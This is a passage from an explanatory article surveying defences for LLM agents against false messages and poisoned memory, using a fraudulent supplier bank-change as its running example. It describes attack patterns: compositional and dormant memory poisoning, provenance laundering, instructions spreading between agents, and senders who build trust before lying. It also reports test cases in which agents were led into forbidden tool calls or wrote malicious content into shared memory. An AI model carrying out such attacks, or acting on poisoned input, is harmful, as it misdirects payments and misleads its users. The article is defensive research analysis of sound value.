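The researchers also chose each threshold in a way that may not suit a purchasing agent. They maximised the rates of correct decisions minus the rates of wrong ones, which equals $2(1 - \alpha - \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the miss rate. This is equivalent to minimising the filter's expected cost only if $p\,C_F = (1-p)\,C_S$, meaning that the frequency of false messages times the cost of missing one equals the frequency of sound messages times the cost of rejecting one. A payment system would meet this condition only by coincidence.

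In tests on groups of four to six agents, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and the layout of the group. A language model asked to score the same six qualities caught only 50% to 68%. When there was no attack, A-Trust flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions the group answered correctly. The groups' error rates without an attack also rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although the paper's text reports a loss below 2%.

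A-Trust's effect on the final answers depended on the attack. In one setup, a group of agents that could all message each other answered physics questions. A-Trust cut the success rate of one attack, which tried to make the group refuse its task, from 94.6% to 23.5%. Against another attack, which rewrote messages to introduce errors, it cut the share of wrong answers from 74.5% to 49.1%. The group with A-Trust got 42.6% wrong even without an attack, so the attack probably didn't cause most of the remaining errors.

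A-Trust needs access to attention weights, which a developer can read from an open-weight model but generally not from a hosted commercial model. But the weights can come from a different model than the one running the agents. With Llama 3.1 8B, A-Trust caught 79% to 89% of malicious messages between agents running on GPT-4o. It took about 0.4 seconds per message, compared with nearly 12 seconds for prompting a model for scores, so a developer could use it to screen every message.

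A subtle, well-formed message can do serious harm. The bank message is relevant, coherent, neutral and well written, and its sender needs only one successful payment. He, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are harder to detect, but suggest that they usually have little effect on the system, which isn't true of this one. Only the factual score could catch it, but the model that produces the score has never seen the supplier's account number. A web search won't help either, because companies rarely publish their suppliers' bank details.

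### Correcting a message on its way

A filter can also try to repair a message. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes ARGUS, a system that places corrective agents between the sender and the recipient. If the correction works, the recipient never receives the false version and so cannot store it.

Checking every message would be expensive, so ARGUS monitors only some of the channels between agents. In the first round it has no messages to study and chooses channels by their position in the network. For a channel $e$, it calculates

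$$\mathrm{Score}_{\text{topo}}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\sigma_{ij}(e)}{\sigma_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest routes from agent $i$ to agent $j$, $\sigma_{ij}(e)$ is the number of those routes that use $e$, and $N$ scales the result. A channel scores highly if much of the group's communication would have to pass through it. ARGUS balances these scores against the need to cover many different senders.

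In ARGUS, a corrective agent reads each message on its channel sentence by sentence, looking for factual claims, gaps in logic and vague wording. It checks anything doubtful against its own model's knowledge and writes a correction with reasons intended to persuade the recipient. It also infers the misinformation's aim. After each round, ARGUS moves its corrective agents to the channels with the highest combined score for position, amount of traffic and similarity to that aim. A falsehood spread through several agents is therefore easier to find.

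To test the system, the researchers wrote MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments and the corresponding truth. They planted the arguments in one agent's instructions, in one agent's tools or in a database that all the agents shared. GPT-4o then gave each final answer a "toxicity" score from 0 to 10 for how far it served the misinformation's aim. Without false arguments, the groups scored 1.28 and completed 87.5% of tasks. The table gives the averages for each way of planting the arguments.

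| Model running the agents | Toxicity, no defence | Toxicity, ARGUS | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.22 | 3.43 | 67.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 3.51 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.59 | 3.25 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.12 | 3.40 | 68.0% | 72.4% |

In the version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, Li and colleagues (2026) report that ARGUS reduced toxicity by 28.17% and improved task success by 10.33%. The second figure appears to be a relative gain, because the average completion rate in the table rose by about seven percentage points, from 70.8% to 78.0%. ARGUS thus undid less than half of the damage. Simply telling the agents to re-examine what they read did much less, lowering average toxicity only from about 4.7 to 4.4.

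The researchers also removed parts of ARGUS to see which mattered. Most of the benefit disappeared when the corrective agents stayed on their original channels or did not correct over several rounds. Telling the corrective agent the truth about each false argument helped only slightly. With arguments planted in an agent's instructions, toxicity was 4.88 without a defence, 3.50 with ARGUS, and 3.32 with ARGUS when the corrective agent was also told the truth. In these tests, then, much of the remaining difficulty was in reaching the right messages or persuading the recipients.

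That result depends on what the tests counted as misinformation. Li and colleagues define it as content that contradicts the knowledge stored in a language model, and they note that information that changes and comes from outside sources will probably need other defences. A supplier's new account number, for example, contradicts nothing in the model. Worse, a corrective agent could mistake a true report of something that changed after its training for misinformation and replace it with outdated information. If the software keeps only the corrected text, the recipient cannot discover the mistake by reading its own memory.

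### Storing a score with the record

The filters above judge a message once, when it arrives. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) store a trust score with each record and use it again at retrieval. Their agent answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code, and keeps past questions and solutions as examples. In the attack, which resembles the bank message, a user tells the agent that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, so that later questions return the wrong person's records.

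Before storing a record, a guard model gives it a score $t$ between 0 and 1, based on whether the code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question and whether the answer is right. Further checks adjust the score. The software can rerun the code in isolation, and it looks for wording typical of known attacks. Only records with a high enough score enter memory. At retrieval, the score falls with the age of the record,

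$$t_{\text{eff}} = t \cdot \delta(\text{age}),$$

where $\delta$ stands for a factor that shrinks over time. The agent ignores records whose effective score is below a threshold, and ranks the rest by both similarity and trust.

Sunil and colleagues tested the defence against 101 attack queries, once with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 records it evaluated, including the harmless ones, and the highest score was 0.4. This kept false records out of the store but left the agent with no memory.

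With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gate evaluated 151 records and stored 82, of which 54 were malicious and 28 were harmless. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. The researchers conclude that the gate worked as a "confidence filter" and not as a "security filter", because it approved any record to which the model assigned high confidence.

The paper describes the problem partly as one of calibration, with one gate too strict and the other too loose, but a different threshold could not have fixed the Gemini run. The malicious and harmless records had identical scores, so any threshold would have kept or removed them all. A lower threshold for the GPT-4o-mini gate would help only if sound records scored higher than malicious ones. With one run per model and a workload made up mostly of attacks, the experiment gives no reliable error rates,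 but it does show that a precise-looking score can fail to distinguish malicious records from harmless ones.

The guard could even compare the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a real guard couldn't do. A purchasing agent, for example, has no answer key for its suppliers' bank accounts.

Lowering trust with age could make the bank case worse. The supplier's real account number may have been in memory for years while the false one arrived this morning, so if both started with the same score, the false one would now rank higher. Old records can also protect against attacks. In another test by the same team, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time when memory was empty, but only 6.67% of the time when memory already held six sound records, two of them about the patient concerned. Decay would gradually weaken that protection unless the agent renewed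 a record's score each time it confirmed the record.

### False beliefs without instructions

Detectors can be very accurate when a message tells the agent what to do. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that travel between assistants in shared documents, tested a commercial classifier called Jev on lists of stored memories. Jev gave the probability that a list showed signs of prompt injection, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a warning.

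| Stored memories | Lists | Flagged | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief with instructions to spread it | 104 | 104 | 0.98 or more |
| Ordinary facts about the user | 104 | 0 | 0.04 or less |
| False belief alone | 5 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.85 |
| Ordinary facts with a legitimate rule or reminder added | 24 | 24 | 0.61 to 0.96 |

The classifier separated the first two groups perfectly. It still caught the attack after the researchers removed every line with a command or web address, and after another model reworded the instructions. But when the researchers removed the instructions and left only the false belief, four of the five lists scored between 0.02 and 0.09, close to or within the range for ordinary facts.

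Five lists are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the one that scored 0.85 shows that some false beliefs do look suspicious. Still, the low scores make sense, because the question was about instructions and these lists contained none. In the last row of the table, the classifier made the opposite error and flagged all 24 lists that contained a legitimate instruction, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. Asking whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user reduced those false alarms from 24 to 4, but that question doesn't help with a belief that contains no instruction.

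In memory, the bank message would be one line with the supplier's name and an account number. This type of classifier would treat it much like a line with the supplier's telephone number. The score would probably be higher if the sender had written the message as an order to use the new account from now on, but an honest supplier might well use the same words.

### Harm spread over several messages

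Even a filter that recognised every individually harmful message could miss harm that arises only when several messages are combined. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases with three types of attack. A direct attack uses one plainly harmful record. A compositional attack spreads the harm over several records that each look plausible. A dormant attack uses a record that has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as a month-end report.

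Without a defence, poisoned memories changed the behaviour of ten models in 55% to 67% of cases, and GPT-5 had the highest rate. Filters applied when memories are written stopped many of the direct attacks but did not reliably stop the other two types.

In a compositional version of the bank fraud, one post might say that the supplier now has two accounts. A week later, another might mention that payments to the newer account clear faster, and a third might give that account's number in reply to a question. Each post is ordinary, and a filter that rejected such posts would also reject much of the channel's useful content.

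Gao and colleagues measure this kind of joint effect by removing records and observing how much the agent's response changes. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change when record $i$ is missing and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when both $i$ and $j$ are missing. The interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose a wrong payment counts as a change of 1. If the agent needs both records to make the payment, removing either or both prevents it, so all three terms are 1 and $\Omega_{ij} = 1$. If the records affect the response separately, $\Omega_{ij}$ is about 0. Two copies of one false record give −1, because only removing both prevents the payment. A filter cannot calculate $\Omega_{ij}$ when the first post arrives, because the other posts and the invoice do not exist yet.

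### What the content of the bank message can reveal

The content is still worth checking. Account numbers in the international IBAN format include check digits, so software can catch almost any single mistyped digit without asking anyone. This check would expose many of an honest clerk's errors, but it won't stop a fraudster who supplies a valid number.

The agent can also compare the message with its own records, which list a different account for the same supplier. This contradiction doesn't show whether the message is genuine, because every genuine change of bank produces one too. But it does show that accepting the message would send money to a new account, so $C_F$ in the cost formula is at least the size of the next payment.

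A content filter can sort messages by what they would change. It might quarantine every message that alters payment details, however credible it sounds, but let through one that changes a delivery time. The filter only has to recognise a message's subject, and similarity of meaning is much better suited to that than to detecting lies. When an honest supplier changes banks, the rule will quarantine its message too, and the agent will need evidence from outside the message to release it.

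## Judging a message by its origin

An agent could receive the same account number in a post in the supplier channel, an entry typed by the company's accountant and a reply from the bank's own system, but it has good reason to treat these messages differently. Defences based on origin limit what a message may influence according to where it came from, so a liar cannot get around them by wording the message better.

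### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are the usual way to establish who sent a message. The sender holds a private key, $k_{\text{priv}}$, and publishes a matching public key, $k_{\text{pub}}$. To sign message $m$, the sender's software computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{priv}}, m)$. The recipient's software then runs $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{pub}}, m, \sigma)$, which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message. If anyone changes one digit of the account number in transit, verification fails. The recipient also needs a reliable list of which public key belongs to which supplier, because an impostor can sign with their own key.

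Many messages between agents lack even this protection. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), messages in A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, have no fields for checking their integrity. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol in which trusted software underneath the agent holds the private key, so the agent's program never handles it. A valid signature then shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone has compromised the software that holds the key. After a fraud, such a record would at least identify the agent that sent the false number.

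But a signature doesn't show that a message is true, since a mistake or a lie can carry a valid one. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol for messages that include proofs of past events, and lists further limits. The protocol cannot make a sender's intentions trustworthy or protect against a compromised signer. It also cannot prove that a fact is current, because a later event may have undone the one in the proof. For example, a supplier's signed notice of a bank change will still verify after the supplier has changed banks again. Finally, the protocol cannot prove that something did not happen, since the sender chooses which records to disclose.

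The sender may also be compromised. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes three studies in which harmful instructions spread from agent to agent, although the attackers had no access to the channels between them. Each compromised agent passed the instructions on through its normal interface. Authenticating the channels would not have been enough to stop the spread, because every message came from the agent named as its sender.

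### How a summary loses its source

A signature covers the exact text of a message. When consolidation condenses a supplier's signed notice and a month of other notes into one line, the supplier's signature no longer matches the text. The agent can sign the new line itself, but that only proves that the agent wrote it. *Signed but Not Safe* points out that summarizing also invalidates the signature on a list of requirements that one agent hands to another.

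*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how a message's origin can be misrecorded when an agent stores it in memory. For example, a web page might suggest a workflow, and the model that writes the agent's memory might record it as the user's established way of working. Such mislabelling can be widespread even when few attacks succeed. In one set of tests, with memories written by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the attacker's action went through in only 8.3% of malicious cases, but 99.0% of the notes presented outside material as the user's history, an accepted workflow or a confirmation.

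Xu and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this, which is that a derived memory may have no more authority than its sources allow. Authority here means the kinds of action that a memory can justify. If $q$ is a claim in the memory and $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources that support it, then

$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \le \min_{o \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(q)} \mathrm{auth}(o).$$

Only a recorded event, such as the user's approval, can raise a claim's authority. The approval must concern the same user, target and type of action as the claim. Rewriting the claim more confidently does not raise its authority.

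Suppose the purchasing agent holds a supplier record that the accountant has confirmed, with a contact name, payment terms and the old account number. Consolidation merges this record with the post about the new account. If the merged record keeps the accountant's authority, the stranger's account number gets that authority too. If the whole record gets only the post's authority, the agent can no longer rely on payment terms that nobody has disputed. The rule avoids both problems because it applies to each claim separately.

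| Claim in the merged record | Source | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Contact name | Accountant's record | Confirmed |
| Payment due in 30 days | Accountant's record | Confirmed |
| New account number | Channel post | External |
| The new account replaces the old one | Both | External |

A careful merge would also keep the old account number. If merging the post deleted that number, an outsider could stop payments to the right account even without the authority to redirect them.

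### Matching authority to risk

Xu and colleagues built this rule into the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), software that sits between an agent's memory and its tools. A language model writes the text of each memory, but the surrounding platform records its source, trust level and history of changes in fields the model cannot edit. The six trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each type of action requires a minimum trust level.

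| Type of action | Examples | Minimum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effects | Sending an email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchases | Booking, payment | User-confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

When the purchasing agent tries to pay the invoice, PPMF traces the payment's details to the memories they came from. It uses explicit references if the agent supplied them and otherwise matches items such as account numbers against the stored metadata. If the match is unclear, it keeps all the candidates and applies the trust level of the least trusted one. The new account number came from the channel post, which is external, so PPMF denies the payment or asks the user to confirm it. The accountant's approval of the payment terms doesn't change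 this, because it concerned a different claim. The agent can still mention the new number when someone asks about the supplier, because reading requires only external authority.

Without a defence, 93.3% of attacks succeeded on a set of 30 synthetic cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. A filter that looked for risky content reduced attack success to 20.0% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a second set with more indirect attacks, the filter stopped none that would otherwise have succeeded. Xu and colleagues also tested PPMF on 726 cases drawn from recorded agent runs, adding 20 irrelevant memories to each. PPMF again stopped every attack. It blocked 1.0% of legitimate actions when the software retrieved 20 memories, but 20.6% when the software retrieved ten, because the search then often missed the record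 of the user's confirmation.

The zero attack success rate follows almost directly from the design. An attack counted as successful only if external memory alone led to an unauthorized high-risk action, which PPMF forbids. The legitimate actions all had recorded confirmations, so PPMF had to allow them whenever it found the record.

In tests with parts of the system removed, checking for signs of provenance after an ordinary summary had no effect because the source was already gone. Keeping the source in the memory's text without enforcing the rule left attack success at 96.7% or more on the synthetic cases, in line with Kwon's finding that agents largely ignore source labels written as text. Enforcing the rule without reliable metadata blocked every attack and every legitimate action on those cases.

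PPMF depends on accurate metadata. In tests, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, and 11.2% succeeded when they gave 10% of actions too low a risk label. With 20% of the metadata missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. The tests did not cover authority passed between agents, so they don't show what would happen if the purchasing agent sent the new number to the bookkeeping agent. An attacker could also persuade the user to confirm a false number, which PPMF is not designed to prevent.

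### Tracing a memory's ancestors

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the ancestry of each memory. It signs every entry and adds it to a log from which nobody can silently delete anything. It also links each entry to its parents, the older entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry.

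Trust labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. For an entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the label is

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \,\in\, P_c} \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and the bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The entry takes the worst label among the parents that influenced it strongly enough. If every link in a chain exceeds the threshold, distrust of the first entry therefore reaches the last, however often a model rewrote the text in between. Before a sensitive tool call, MemLineage checks the labels of the memories that support it.

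Ouyang and Hou tested three types of attack in a fixed simulation. It shows clearly where signatures stop working.

| How the false entry reaches memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a sender with no registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Through a route the agent accepts, under the agent's own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| As the agent's own summary of untrusted text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

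These tests check a mechanism using scripted agents, with no variation between runs. In a small test with real models, an untrusted document led GPT-5.3-Codex to make the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate fell from 2 of 10 trials to none. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call. These samples are too small to measure the benefit precisely.

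MemLineage can also repair a tool call by replacing a value from an unauthorized source with one from a trusted source. Ouyang and Hou tested it on six banking tasks, using an agent set up to trust instructions found in tool output. The attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Blocking the bad payments let the agent complete two of the six original tasks, while repairing them let it complete four. If the purchasing agent used this method, it might replace the new account number with the accountant's old one. That would stop a thief, but if the supplier had really changed banks, the payment would go to a closed account.

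The weights are MemLineage's weakest part. A second model can estimate them by scoring each parent's influence. Suppose the first rewrite gets a weight of 0.9 and each later one gets 70% of the previous weight. By the fifth rewrite, the weight is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. If $\tau$ is 0.3, that link no longer counts, and an entry with no strong links is trusted by default. The same failure occurs if the software never recorded the untrusted parent, or if an attacker surrounds the false claim with enough trusted material to lower its weight.

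The merged supplier record could cause this failure with no effort from the attacker. Nearly all of the record comes from the accountant, so a model might score the post's influence as low even though the post supplied the number that determines where the money goes. Giving every entry in the context full weight would prevent this, but it would also spread distrust to notes that the post did not influence. Ouyang and Hou suggest stricter settings, including one that denies sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents. In their tests, that setting also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly.

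### Fixing authority on arrival

Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that attackers can manipulate the links that trace a memory to its source, as well as its content. An agent may summarize a stranger's text and lose the link to the stranger, or a trusted tool may repeat what the stranger wrote. An attacker can also plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm each other.

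Louck's scheme, TMA-NM, sets each item's authority when the item enters memory, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. The scheme does not estimate how strong the influence was. An untrusted value can justify a payment or similar action only if at least two independent trusted sources support it or the user gives a new approval. The agent can use that approval only once, for a specific action, value and amount.

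Louck gives an internal company register and a confirmation from the bank as an example of two independent sources. Just after a genuine change of bank, the register would still list the old account, so the purchasing agent would have to ask the user. The register would also offer no independent support if an employee had copied the new number into it from the channel post. TMA-NM does not count two sources as independent if they belong to the same domain, meaning that they share an owner or an upstream source, but this works only if the connection has been identified.

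In a test on three models, one compromised source was never enough to authorize an attack. When two compromised sources shared a domain, 67% of attacks succeeded if the software only counted sources, and none succeeded if it recognised the shared domain. Two independently compromised sources also let 67% of attacks through, and requiring a third source stopped them.

Louck compared the scheme with several other approaches on eight models. The false memory kept its original form in the direct attack, but had passed through a summary, a trusted tool or a set of planted copies in the laundered attacks.

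| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% |
| Ancestry links | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All four allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources corroborated. TMA-NM always required the user's confirmation for legitimate actions without that support. Louck wrote the competing defences to represent general approaches, so the 47% figure does not measure MemLineage itself. Like PPMF, the scheme assumes that the software assigns the correct origin to each message.

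A program called a model checker confirmed the scheme's main security property in all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck also gives an argument, partly worked out by hand, that the result does not depend on those limits. The property covers only actions with consequences, so false memories can still influence what the agent tells people. For example, an employee who asked for the supplier's account number could get the false one and make the payment themselves.

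### Hiding untrusted text from the acting model

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models so that the one that acts never sees unconfirmed text. A reader model searches untrusted memory but has no tools. The acting model chooses tools and makes plans, but it sees untrusted material only as opaque references, which identify each text without revealing its contents. This is the strictest form of quarantine among these systems, because the acting model cannot read a message until someone has confirmed it.

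In the bank case, PerMIT would store the channel post as untrusted and report to the acting model only that the tool call had finished. Three weeks later, an employee types a request to pay the supplier's invoice. The acting model sends a query for the account number, and the reader searches untrusted memory. The acting model receives a reference, which looks the same whether or not the reader found anything. It then passes the reference to the payment tool in place of the account number.

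The software then opens the reference and shows the employee the exact number, its source and the original request. If the employee rejects the number, the payment doesn't go through. If the employee accepts it, the software makes a confirmed copy for the payment tool, but the original post stays untrusted.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this process. The Action Integrity theorem guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The Reasoning Integrity theorem compares two runs that start in the same visible state, with the same user input, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted memories may differ in any way. Let $D$ be the complete record of what the software displayed for confirmation and what the user decided, and let $B$ be the acting model's behaviour.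 Then

$$D_1 = D_2 \;\Rightarrow\; B_1 = B_2.$$

Untrusted text can therefore affect the acting model only by changing something in that record.

The proof checker Lean has verified both theorems for runs of any length with a single user. The verification covers a mathematical model of PerMIT and does not establish that a real product implements that model correctly. It also does not cover the timing of the system's responses, which could in principle leak information.

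Neither theorem shows that a confirmed value is true. The Action Integrity theorem assumes that the user intends each value they accept, and it would still hold if the employee approved a thief's account. Few people can recognise a supplier's account number by sight, so the employee would still need to call the supplier or ask the bank. An approval also covers the same value in the same tool from then on, whatever the amount or purpose of later payments, so one mistake could be costly.

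A language model can decide whether to accept a request instead of a person. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in one session that takes effect in another. No attack succeeded when the acting model or a small Qwen model checked each request. But only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, even when the software accepted every request. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how well the checkers recognise attacks, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to fool the checkers. Across the four main models, the checkers wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of sound requests.

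PerMIT can also share confirmations among users. Once enough people have accepted an item for a tool, others can use it without confirming it again. In a simulated community of 120 users, each user needed 38% fewer approvals than they would have alone. Under the error rates that Jiang and colleagues assumed for honest reviewers, each attempt to get a false item accepted for sharing had less than a 0.9% chance of success. The risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all run on one model. A supplier's bank details would probably have too few independent reviewers to be shared this way.

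PerMIT and TMA-NM differ most in what the acting model can read and in how long an approval lasts.

| | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed text | The acting model can read it and use it in answers | The acting model sees only a reference |
| Ways to release a value for a payment | Two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval | Confirmation by a person or a checking model |
| Scope of one approval | One specific action, once | The same value in the same tool, repeatedly |
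| Output of a trusted tool | Trusted if all its inputs are trusted | Untrusted until confirmed |
| Machine-checked proof | Small model, extended partly by hand | Single user, runs of any length |

For payments, the single-use approval in TMA-NM is safer, because a mistaken approval puts only one payment at risk. PerMIT offers better protection when a false answer could do harm by itself. But an agent that reads a busy channel through PerMIT would need a confirmation for each post before the acting model could use that post in its plans, which would remove much of the benefit of automation.

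Neither scheme counts a sender's past accuracy in the sender's favor, which would require estimating the sender's reliability. A new account number from a supplier with ten years of accurate notices would need the same confirmation as one from a stranger.

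## Learning from past exchanges whom to trust

A trust record lets an agent treat those two senders differently. It is a stored estimate of how reliable a sender has been, and the software updates it after each exchange. A-Trust, the filter that reads attention patterns, also keeps trust records. Each update requires a judgment about whether a past message was accurate. The purchasing agent can easily check a delivery date by seeing whether the goods arrive that day, but nobody may ever check a supplier's remark about next year's prices.

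### Counting true and false messages

Many trust records count outcomes in the way that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online trade. Suppose a sender has sent $n_T$ messages that proved true and $n_F$ that proved false. If the agent began by treating every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate is now

$$r = \frac{n_T + 1}{n_T + n_F + 2}.$$

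A stranger starts at 0.5, and a sender with eight true messages and no false ones has 9/10, or 0.9. The formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is. The width of the curve shows how uncertain the estimate is. One true message out of two and 100 out of 200 both give a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. An agent that stores only the mean can't tell a stranger from a sender who is wrong half the time.

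To decide what to do with the next message, the agent can compare the expected cost of believing it with the cost of a check, $C_Q$. If $r$ is a fair estimate for this message and $C_F$ is again the cost of a stored falsehood, the agent should accept without checking when

$$(1 - r)\,C_F < C_Q.$$

Suppose a telephone call to the supplier costs $20 in staff time. If a wrong delivery date would cost $100, then at $r = 0.9$ the expected cost of trusting the message is $10, so the agent can accept the date. If the message could divert a payment of $50,000, the expected cost is $5,000, so the agent should arrange the call. It could skip that call only if $r$ were above 0.9996, which takes about 2,500 true messages in a row. A trust record therefore mainly saves the agent from checking messages that can do little harm.

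### Senders who build trust and then betray it

The estimate also assumes that the sender will keep behaving as before. ElSalamouny (2009) calls the beta model static because it gives each sender one fixed probability of success. A swindler can exploit this assumption by sending eight honest notices to make a false ninth one more credible.

The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. Before adding each new outcome, the software multiplies both counts by a factor below 1. The table compares no discount with a factor of 0.8 for a sender who tells the truth eight times and then lies.

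| Point in the sequence | $r$ without forgetting | $r$ with a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| After eight true messages | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| After the first lie | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After the second lie | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| After the third lie | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| After the ninth lie | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Without forgetting, the estimate falls below one half only at the ninth lie. With forgetting, it does so at the third.

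The faster reaction also lowers the scores of honest senders. With a factor of 0.8, the record never holds more than five messages' worth of evidence, so even a supplier that has told the truth for ten years cannot score above 0.86. An agent that required 0.9 would never trust anyone. A single mistyped digit would lower that supplier's score from 0.86 to 0.71, and five more true messages would raise it only to 0.81. Without forgetting, a supplier with 100 true messages and one error would score 0.98. Forgetting also helps patient liars, because a lie has only about 1% of its original weight after twenty true messages.

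A caught liar may be able to open a new account instead of waiting for its score to recover. Its score after the third lie is 0.48, while a new account starts at 0.5. A lower starting score is safer on a message board where one person can open many accounts, but honest newcomers then take longer to earn trust.

Some systems let a lie lower trust more than a truthful message raises it. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a beta record in which trust rises slowly through good conduct and can collapse after one confirmed harmful act. The evidence comes from audits of earlier interactions, so an audit that mistook a clerk's error for malice would reduce trust in an honest supplier for a long time.

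In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested how trust scores change when an agent behaves well at first and then turns against the others sharing its memory store. Each simulated agent started with a trust score of 0.667 and carried out 200 operations. Honest agents ended at 0.945, and an agent that planted false memories throughout ended at 0.048. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the software stops an agent from writing or deleting.

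If every bad operation added the same amount of negative evidence, that block would have come only after about 77 of them, when trust dropped below 0.3. The paper is unclear about the weights. It describes a rule under which scores start at 1.0 and move in small steps, but reports results from a beta distribution. If that distribution had weighted good and bad operations equally, trust would have ended near 0.50, so the bad ones must have counted for more.

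SuperLocalMemory's verdicts come from the software's own signals. Consistent writing raises an agent's trust, while contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. Contradictions are a poor guide in the bank case because a genuine change of bank causes one, while a false number for a new supplier doesn't.

No trust record prevents the first lie, which arrives when the sender's score is at its highest.

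### Judging an adviser by its advice

An agent that can evaluate a sender's recommendations can start judging the sender before any outcome is known. Robinson and colleagues, who found that advisers could mislead six frontier models, used this idea to build a "vigilance harness", software that sends the model three separate queries for each decision.

One query reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice, so persuasive wording cannot influence the rating. A third asks for the agent's own choice, also without the advice. The software then treats the rating $v$ as evidence about the adviser. The likelihoods that the adviser is helpful or malicious are

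$$\ell_{\text{help}} = \frac{1+v}{2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1-v}{2}.$$

Let $\lambda$ be the current estimate of the adviser's usefulness, between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate,

$$P = \frac{\ell_{\text{help}}\,\lambda}{\ell_{\text{help}}\,\lambda + \ell_{\text{harm}}\,(1-\lambda)},$$

and the software moves part of the way towards it:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(P - \lambda).$$

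If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, a recommendation rated −0.6 gives $P = 0.2$ and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.41. Finally, the software compares $\lambda$ with $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the agent follows the adviser only when $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$.

The table compares the harness with the two-sentence warning from the same study.

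| Protection | Solved with misleading advice | Solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to misleading advice, twice as many as the warning did. But it lowered the score by 17.2 points when the advice was good. On average, it was not much better than ignoring advisers, which would score 71.2% in both columns.

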